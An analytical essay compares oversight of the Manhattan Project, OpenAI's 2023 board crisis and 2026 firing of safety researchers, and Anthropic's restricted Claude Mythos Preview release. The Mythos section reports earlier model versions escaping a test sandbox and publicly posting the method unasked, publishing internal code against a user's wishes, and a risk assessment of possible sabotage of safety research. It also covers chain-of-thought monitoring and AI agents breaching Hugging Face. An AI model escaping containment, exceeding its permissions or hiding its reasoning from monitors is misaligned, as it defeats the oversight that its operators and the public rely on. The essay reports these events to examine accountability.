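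Kokotajlo's remark that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did is therefore true of nearly every member, and on technical matters probably of the seven leaders too. Members outside that group did know that a huge secret project existed. They had voted to fund it, and some had met its officials, but they couldn't debate it because they didn't know its purpose.

Kokotajlo also says that the project's leaders kept it secret partly because they feared Congress would cut off the money. The evidence for this is mixed. Patterson called getting funds while protecting the secret a "constant problem", but the congressional leaders who were told about the project approved the money at once. Officials seem to have worried at least as much about blame. In March 1945 James Byrnes, then a senior White House official, warned Roosevelt that if the bomb failed, the project would face "relentless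 investigation and criticism".

### Whether a test could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. An atomic explosion is hot enough that nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nuclei, the reaction would spread around the world.

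Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, did the calculations and concluded that this would not happen. Very hot air also loses energy, mainly as radiation, and the reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the air loses it. Physicists expressed the margin as a safety factor:

$$S = \frac{\text{rate of energy loss}}{\text{rate of energy gain from fusion}}$$

The reaction dies out if $S$ is greater than 1. Teller later went over the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. They deliberately overestimated how readily nitrogen would react, and still found that $S$ stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could produce in the air. They recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Historian Alex Wellerstein's *Document list*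 for Restricted Data dates their report to August 1946, more than a year after the first test.

The people who checked the calculation were among the best physicists alive, and Oppenheimer encouraged scientists at Los Alamos to discuss their work across teams. Any of them could have challenged the calculation. Physicists outside the project and people living near the test site could not, because they did not know about the test. Oppenheimer or Groves could have postponed it. Truman could have forbidden it, but he had no scientific adviser from outside the project to consult.

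The physicists were right, so secrecy did no harm in this case. But they could also write down the reaction they feared and estimate its size. Kokotajlo expects similar arguments inside a secret AGI project, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation".

### The decision to use the bomb

Stimson set up the Interim Committee in May 1945 to advise on wartime secrecy, public announcements and the control of atomic energy after the war. It also advised on using the bomb. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes the committee as largely military, but all eight members were civilians:

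| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Henry Stimson, chairman | Secretary of War |
| George Harrison, deputy chairman | Stimson's assistant and an insurance executive |
| James Byrnes | Truman's personal representative |
| Ralph Bard | Under Secretary of the Navy |
| William Clayton | Assistant Secretary of State |
| Vannevar Bush | Head of the wartime research office |
| James Conant | President of Harvard |
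| Karl Compton | President of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |

Marshall and Groves attended some meetings, and a panel of four project scientists, including Oppenheimer, gave technical advice. No sitting member of Congress took part. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb on a Japanese war factory surrounded by workers' homes, as soon as possible and without warning.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were meanwhile drafting a different proposal. James Franck and six colleagues argued in *The "Franck Report"* (1945) that a surprise attack would damage trust in the United States and make an arms race more likely. They wanted to demonstrate the bomb to the world first by exploding it somewhere uninhabited. They wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy, but felt obliged to speak because so few people knew of the danger.

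Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so Franck gave it to an assistant. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticising it for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. Historians do not know whether Stimson ever read the report. The scientific panel considered a demonstration but said on 16 June that it could propose none likely to end the war. At the end of June Bard changed his mind and urged giving Japan some warning, but the recommendation did not change.

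Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, tried to reach the President directly. He had already met Byrnes in May. By Szilard's account, Byrnes said that Congress would want to know what the $2 billion had paid for, and asked how anyone could get more money for atomic research without showing results. If Szilard's account is accurate, hiding the cost from Congress had given officials a reason to use the bomb.

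In July Szilard and 69 other scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard sent it through the Army, the official channel. Groves held it until 1 August and then had it delivered to Stimson's office. Truman was still abroad after the Potsdam conference and almost certainly did not see the petition before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

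Even Truman, who had the final say, may not have been told enough to understand what he was approving. In an interview with Will Thomas for the American Institute of Physics, Wellerstein explains why he came to doubt that anyone had briefed the President in detail on how the military would use the bomb. Truman wrote in his journal at Potsdam that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children", but Hiroshima was a city full of civilians.

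Most of the scientists also knew little about the planning. Makhijani discusses a memo from early in the project that shows officials were already considering the Japanese fleet at Truk as a target and had decided against using the bomb on Germany. Bethe was amazed when Makhijani told him about it decades later. Many scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb.

It is hard to know whether more outside scrutiny would have changed the outcome. The war was still killing large numbers of people, and a Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% of Americans approved of the bombings. A wider group might well have made the same choice, though it would at least have heard the arguments for a warning or a demonstration before the attack.

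### Civilian control after the war

The government published a technical history of the project, the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945. Congress then spent a year arguing about who should control atomic energy. An early bill, which grew out of the Interim Committee's work, would have left the armed forces with a large role. Many project scientists lobbied against it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. It also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and required the commission to keep that committee "fully and currently informed". Legislators no longer depended on a friendly Secretary of War to learn about the atomic program. The Senate used its power to confirm commissioners immediately, holding hearings from January to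 March 1947 that are described in the official history, *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972).

The Act restricted nearly all information about atomic weapons, and in the early years the Joint Committee preferred not to know how many bombs the country had. But the committee was a permanent body with a legal right to ask, whereas during the war Engel had obtained only a tour and perhaps a list of costs.

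### Why the wartime secrecy made sense

Officials in 1942 believed they were in a race with Germany. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, they kept the project secret to hide it from the Axis powers, avoid giving Germany a reason to speed up its own work, prevent sabotage, and preserve surprise. A public debate in Congress would have defeated most of these aims.

The German programme had stalled by mid-1942, but according to Atomic Archive, the United States had little reliable intelligence about it until late in the war. Fear of a German bomb was reasonable when the project began, but much less so after Allied investigators in Europe found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. Very few people knew enough to ask whether the plans should change, and Patterson was still turning away questions in February 1945.

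The need to keep secrets from Germany also doesn't explain every refusal. Stimson could have regularly briefed a small committee and given it its own scientist without telling the public anything. He trusted seven legislators with the secret, so he could probably have trusted them with more of the decisions.

### How far the comparison fits AI companies

AI companies today most resemble the project in how they control what overseers learn. Patterson chose which costs Engel would see, much as a company chooses what to put in a system card. Franck and Szilard had to send their objections through the organisation they were criticising, and an AI company's safety researchers may have to do the same. Foreign spies may also learn more about an AI company than legislators do, as they did about the project in 1945.

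Some differences from the Manhattan Project would make it harder for an AI company to hide the existence of a powerful system. Several AI companies compete with one another and sell their products to the public. Anyone can use a released AI model to form a rough idea of what the next might do, whereas the public in 1944 had no smaller atomic bomb to judge from. Employees can also resign and talk to reporters more easily than wartime workers could.

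In other ways the Manhattan Project was easier to hold to account than a privately funded company. Groves answered to an elected President, and the War Department had to return to Congress for money, so the seven leaders had a chance to refuse it. The project also needed factories and a workforce so large that rumours reached Congress, whereas a company may be able to improve its software without any such visible signs.

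The bomb's secrecy also had a natural end, because using the weapon revealed that it existed. Congress could then design permanent oversight, but the main decision had already been made without Congress. An AI company that keeps its best models in-house may never reveal that they exist.

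## OpenAI's board in 2023 and its dismissed researchers in 2026

Congress could have cut off the Manhattan Project's money, but most members did not know what they were paying for. OpenAI's directors had more direct power because they could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They did so in November 2023 because they no longer trusted what he told them, but he was back within five days. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over what staff may tell outside experts. Both cases show how overseers can lose a source of information, since directors depend on management and outside experts depend partly on staff.

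### The board's legal power

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they considered that the most trustworthy structure for building AGI, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). In 2019 they added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' returns. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and the nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

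The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The three outside members were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Any four members could remove Altman without asking investors, a court or a regulator.

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman as chief executive. Their public statement said, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job.

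### What the directors say they did not know

Toner gave some examples on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to Toner, he also lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper he thought too critical of OpenAI.

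The complaint about safety processes is more serious than those about ChatGPT and the fund, because directors who get a wrong answer about a safety check have few other ways to learn the truth. OpenAI's staff had seen ChatGPT as a modest preview built on technology that customers could already use, so Altman may not have thought it worth a board discussion. OpenAI said that Altman had no financial interest in the fund.

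Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, describes such a case in her 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*. Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The outside directors heard about this only because an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a board meeting.

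Altman said in May 2024 that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject.

In a deposition on 1 October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that the outside directors had asked him to collect his evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his removal "disappear".

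The deposition also showed weaknesses in the evidence. Most of the screenshots had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of her second-hand claims with the people involved. He called the board's process rushed and its members inexperienced. Directors would normally ask management for more information, but these directors thought that asking would warn Altman. They therefore acted on evidence that nobody had checked against his account.

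### How Altman returned

The directors told Microsoft about the dismissal only minutes before they told the public, although Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. They made Murati interim chief executive. Other executives demanded evidence that Altman had not been candid, but according to Hagey the directors felt they could not give it without exposing Murati as a source. Staff had to choose between Altman, whom most of them liked, and a few directors who would not explain their decision.

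By 20 November Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price valuing OpenAI at $86 billion.

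Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. If OpenAI's staff had moved there, they could have continued much the same work outside the nonprofit's control. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that Toner had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That might have been true if the work had stopped, but it would probably have moved to Microsoft, whose directors answered to shareholders.

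On the night of 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. The departing directors won some concessions: Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, D'Angelo kept his seat, and the company agreed to an independent investigation.

The staff saw far more of Altman than the directors did, and may have been right about him. But most employees had not seen the memo either, so their letter is weak evidence of whether he had misled the directors.

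### What the WilmerHale review found

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed the former directors and many others, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024 but not the report itself.

According to the summary of the investigation, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary said the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman got his board seat back the same month. Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, wrote that the investigation had exonerated him. That is stronger than the summary's wording, since Altman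 could have misled the board even if it did not have to dismiss him.

The finding about safety is also narrow, because directors can lose confidence in what a chief executive tells them about safety checks without believing that any product is dangerous. After the review, Toner and McCauley said they had told investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The summary did not address whether WilmerHale thought Altman had deceived anyone, and outsiders cannot tell without the report.

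OpenAI added directors and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. It restructured in 2025, but its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the business. The foundation therefore keeps its formal power over management, but it still depends on what management and staff choose to tell it.

### From exit agreements to a right to warn

Until 2024 OpenAI also restricted what former staff could say. In May of that year Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or mention that the promise existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, believing he would lose most of his family's wealth.

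Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers* quotes Altman's reply that the provision for cancelling shares "should never have been" in any document, and that he had not known about it. OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares. It then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Those released could criticise OpenAI but still had to keep its confidential information secret. In October 2024, OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy, which describes internal channels for complaints and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies.

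Current staff had other reasons for caution. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo saw a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, as the company's communications and lobbying staff gained influence over what researchers could publish.

In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter on the "right to warn". Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* counts eleven signatories from OpenAI, most of them anonymous. The signatories asked the companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and not to punish people who warn the public. OpenAI told Techopedia that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and would keep engaging with governments and civil society.

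Before the 2026 dispute, in April 2024, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said OpenAI had formally warned him earlier for sending directors a memo about poor security, and had cited that memo when it fired him. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the company was still discouraging staff from informing the board months after the dispute over Altman's candour.

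### What the three researchers were working on

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. Before Korbak and Balesni joined, they led a 2025 paper on the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce while working on a problem. They argued that companies should preserve this record because people can read it to see what a model is planning.

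The fullest account of the dismissals is a *Wall Street Journal* report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would reason for longer and write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose roughly two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

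Meanwhile OpenAI was investigating how its agents had in July broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, limited access to its records and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak argued inside the company that METR needed more access. Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property out of view. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt both on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app that can delete messages automatically.

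### The leak investigation and the dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. The chief scientist called the report "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source, and its investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt. The investigators called in the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

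OpenAI announced the dismissals on 1 October. Early reports said the three had given confidential information to an outside safety organisation, and many readers took this to mean that they had passed secrets to METR. But the *Journal* later reported that the suspected leak concerned model designs, and that the suspected recipient had worked with both Redwood and METR. Greenblatt denies giving any confidential information to The Information. METR has since hired him.

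All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and they describe different reasons for their dismissal:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
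| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and reported the last incident herself |

On 8 October they published a letter asking OpenAI's leadership to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and let its researchers talk openly with the wider safety field. They said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

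OpenAI answered the next day in a statement, which appears in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the letter about monitoring. OpenAI also told NPR, whose report KJZZ published as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each of the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

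### Which account is more convincing

OpenAI had a secret to protect, because a model's design could help competitors. It had not approved Signal for this work, and messages that delete themselves leave no record that could clear the sender. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice". They protect a conversation from hackers, but they also hide it from an employer with a legitimate reason to check what its staff have disclosed.

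The company had also tolerated a good deal of criticism. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes an 11 September post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. According to the researchers' letter, nearly 400 employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. It seems unlikely that OpenAI dismissed these three simply for having such opinions.

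But OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says they mishandled, and the three say they never received a written explanation. Its account of Wang's case is especially unclear because a spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. Employers usually keep personnel matters private, but here that privacy leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the company was investigating a leak or retaliating.

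The dismissals could deter staff from speaking up even if OpenAI was justified. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral source, but the fear would be reasonable, since employees cannot easily avoid breaking a rule that nobody has explained. An evaluator may not know which tests or logs to ask for, so it needs staff to speak candidly. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors.

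### What happened afterwards

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information.

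According to the same letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. The employees had used the internal route that companies recommend, but their warnings did not reach a legislator who asked OpenAI directly.

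The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut off METR. Instead, on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Staff still cannot speak freely through at least one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

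That day California also sued OpenAI over its testing and monitoring. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. If the state's figures are right, investigators learned of many incidents that OpenAI had not made public, but they began investigating only in September, after the attack had become known.

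### What whistleblower law protects

Employees who take a concern to a government agency have much stronger legal protection than those who take it to a private evaluator. The relevant California laws are the state's general whistleblower statute and SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026 that also requires developers to report certain incidents. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bipartisan federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee.

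| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees in any industry | A suspected breach of the law | Government, police, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| SB 53 | Employees of developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
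| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a serious danger, or a security lapse that could allow theft of AI technology | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or a superior |

SB 53 sets a high threshold by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Someone who reported a smaller hack might be better protected under the general law, if they reasonably suspected that the company had broken a statute. SB 53 also leaves out many employees who could come across evidence of danger, such as an engineer or an executive's assistant with no safety duties. The federal bill would cover them.

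None of these measures lists a private evaluator or a journalist as a protected recipient. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says he knows of no existing law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations. He thinks there probably shouldn't be one, though he does not conclude that OpenAI was right to dismiss the three researchers. Federal trade-secret law doesn't mention evaluators either. It gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law.

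A company would reasonably worry if any employee could give its designs to any group that claimed to study safety, since such groups also work with competitors and their staff move to other jobs. But the Attorney General's office may lack the expertise to interpret a training log, whereas METR exists to do so. A narrower protection could cover disclosures to an evaluator the company has already admitted, provided they concern the evaluator's assessment and fall under the same duty of confidence.

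SB 53 might protect what Balesni told a senior OpenAI executive, and perhaps a director, if he reasonably believed he was describing a catastrophic danger and not simply arguing against a research plan. In a lawsuit, he would first have to show that this disclosure contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could order OpenAI to produce the findings of its leak investigation.

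SB 53 also gives directors a source of information that the 2023 board lacked. Large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously, and must give officers and directors the reports and the company's response at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person does not receive it. Directors therefore do not have to rely on chance conversations with worried employees. However, the rule covers only catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53, so a chief executive's general lack of candour could still go unreported.

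## Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of who gets access

OpenAI's directors and outside evaluators depended on what people inside the company chose to tell them. Anthropic volunteered far more about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 but did not put on general sale. It published roughly 300 pages about the model, but by then its staff had been using it for six weeks, and the company alone had decided who else would get access.

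### From internal use to release

During training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. Staff could normally start using a new model once routine tests looked good. This time, the company kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team of its own specialists checked whether it might act against Anthropic from inside the company's systems. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February.

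The public first heard of the model when a draft blog post leaked. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes the leak to human error and a misconfigured publishing system. The leak became known on 26 March, according to DataLearnerAI's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card深度解读* (2026), which cites Fortune for the date.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since internal use began |
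|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff begin using an early version | 0 |
| Unknown, probably March | First outside partners begin using it | Unknown |
| Unknown, before 7 April | Anthropic briefs US officials | Unknown |
| 26 March | Leaked draft reveals the model | 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and its partner programme, Project Glasswing | 42 |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to the programme | 98 |
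| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 105 |
| 12 June | US government restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them | 108 |
| 26 June | Government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | 122 |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | 126 |
| 1 July | Customers regain access to Fable 5 | 127 |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access for security professionals | 224 |

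Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks", so they probably started in March. Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials before the launch, including people at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure from hackers, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Platformer gives no date for the briefings. A briefing in February would have given CISA six weeks to prepare, and one in early April almost no time.

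The public learned of Mythos Preview from the leak, a month into internal use. The official announcement came six weeks after internal use began, which is still shorter than the three to nine months Kokotajlo had guessed was typical. Most people had to wait 105 days to use a model of the same class, Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners.

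### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first time it had done so for a model it was not putting on general sale. Charnock and colleagues cite the card's detailed test results as evidence that reporting on internal models need not be too burdensome, though they note that there is no standard procedure for it.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separately assesses what the model might do inside the company if it were misaligned. According to the report, staff used the model for research, model training, security and work on safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions considered in the report, such as sabotaging safety research. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised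 the rating to "low" for the successors Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them, on average, about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. Anthropic argues that research does not speed up by the same factor, because testing new ideas also takes computing power. It estimates that overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed.

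Anthropic does not publish the formula behind this estimate, but its figures allow a rough reconstruction. Suppose that a productivity gain of $u$ multiplies the pace of progress by $u^{\varepsilon}$. If a 40-fold gain would double the pace, then

$$40^{\varepsilon} = 2, \qquad \varepsilon \approx 0.19, \qquad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3.$$

On these assumptions the model made Anthropic's research about 30% faster.

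Anthropic also claims that AI did not cause a recent speedup in its models' progress, which is much harder to check. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the models' rate of improvement rose by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where one divides the data. If AI had caused the change, Anthropic might have been close to its own danger threshold, at which AI compresses two years of research progress into one. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances and concluded that they had made them without significant help from AI. It calls these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

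The company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, relying mainly on conversations with employees and observation of how they worked. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. It also surveyed 18 people about the model's abilities. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic did not ask the respondents follow-up questions, though it suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had with the previous model.

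Anthropic openly reported a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a closed computer and contact a researcher. It did, and then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Another version published internal code on the open web against a user's wishes. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff, and that the 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour.

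Outside testers might have missed it too. The reviewers had struggled to recreate the long working sessions in which such behaviour appears, and a small group of outside pilot users reported no serious incidents. But if outsiders had known about the model in February, they could at least have asked whether one day was long enough.

Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of the risk assessment because they could help people misuse the model or would reveal valuable commercial information. Its technical staff could read the full text, and the company promised to show that text to some external reviewers, who would also comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

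### What outsiders could confirm

Anthropic restricted the model mainly because of its hacking ability. The company said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Publishing the unfixed flaws would have helped attackers, so for many of these flaws Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. The hash does not reveal the document, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the text has not changed. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw was real or how serious it was.

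Anthropic also gave the model to external testers, including government organisations. The system card summarises their cyber results without naming the testers. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The results indicated that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks from start to finish without human help. But it failed a simulation of industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed environment for running software safely.

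The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks and could find and exploit flaws on its own. These findings independently support the main reason Anthropic gave for restricting access. But outsiders cannot learn from them whether the productivity figures are accurate or whether humans made the research advances behind the model, and those claims matter more for judging what happened inside the company.

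### The decisions Anthropic made alone

Anthropic has a written policy for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but according to a footnote in the system card, this policy did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic's leaders chose to withhold it anyway, but less cautious leaders could have sold it to everyone without breaking the policy.

The company also chose who would get the model. It named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It covered much of the cost with up to $100 million in usage credits. These were sensible choices for protecting widely used software. Including Amazon, Google and Microsoft also suited Anthropic commercially, since all three sell access to its models.

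According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the original group underrepresented power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic added organisations from those industries on 2 June, 56 days after the launch. It estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so this was a long time to be without the tool. The announcement does not name the new members, though it says they come from more than 15 countries and must meet Anthropic's security requirements. Even after the expansion, the programme had only about 200 organisations, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

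Anthropic also decided which governments to inform. Its launch announcement mentions discussions only with US officials. Relations with Washington were poor at the time because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government had responded by trying to label the company a supply-chain risk, and a judge had blocked the label while the case continued. Anthropic told Platformer that it had offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, but Platformer could not find out whether anyone had accepted.

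Finally, Anthropic set the conditions for wider access. On 2 June it said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other company had yet developed. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. The safeguards may well have been ready by then, since Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before the launch, and American and British government testers were among those who had tried to break them. But Anthropic decided what counted as ready, and readers of the two announcements could not tell whether the safeguards had improved in that week or the company had lowered its standard.

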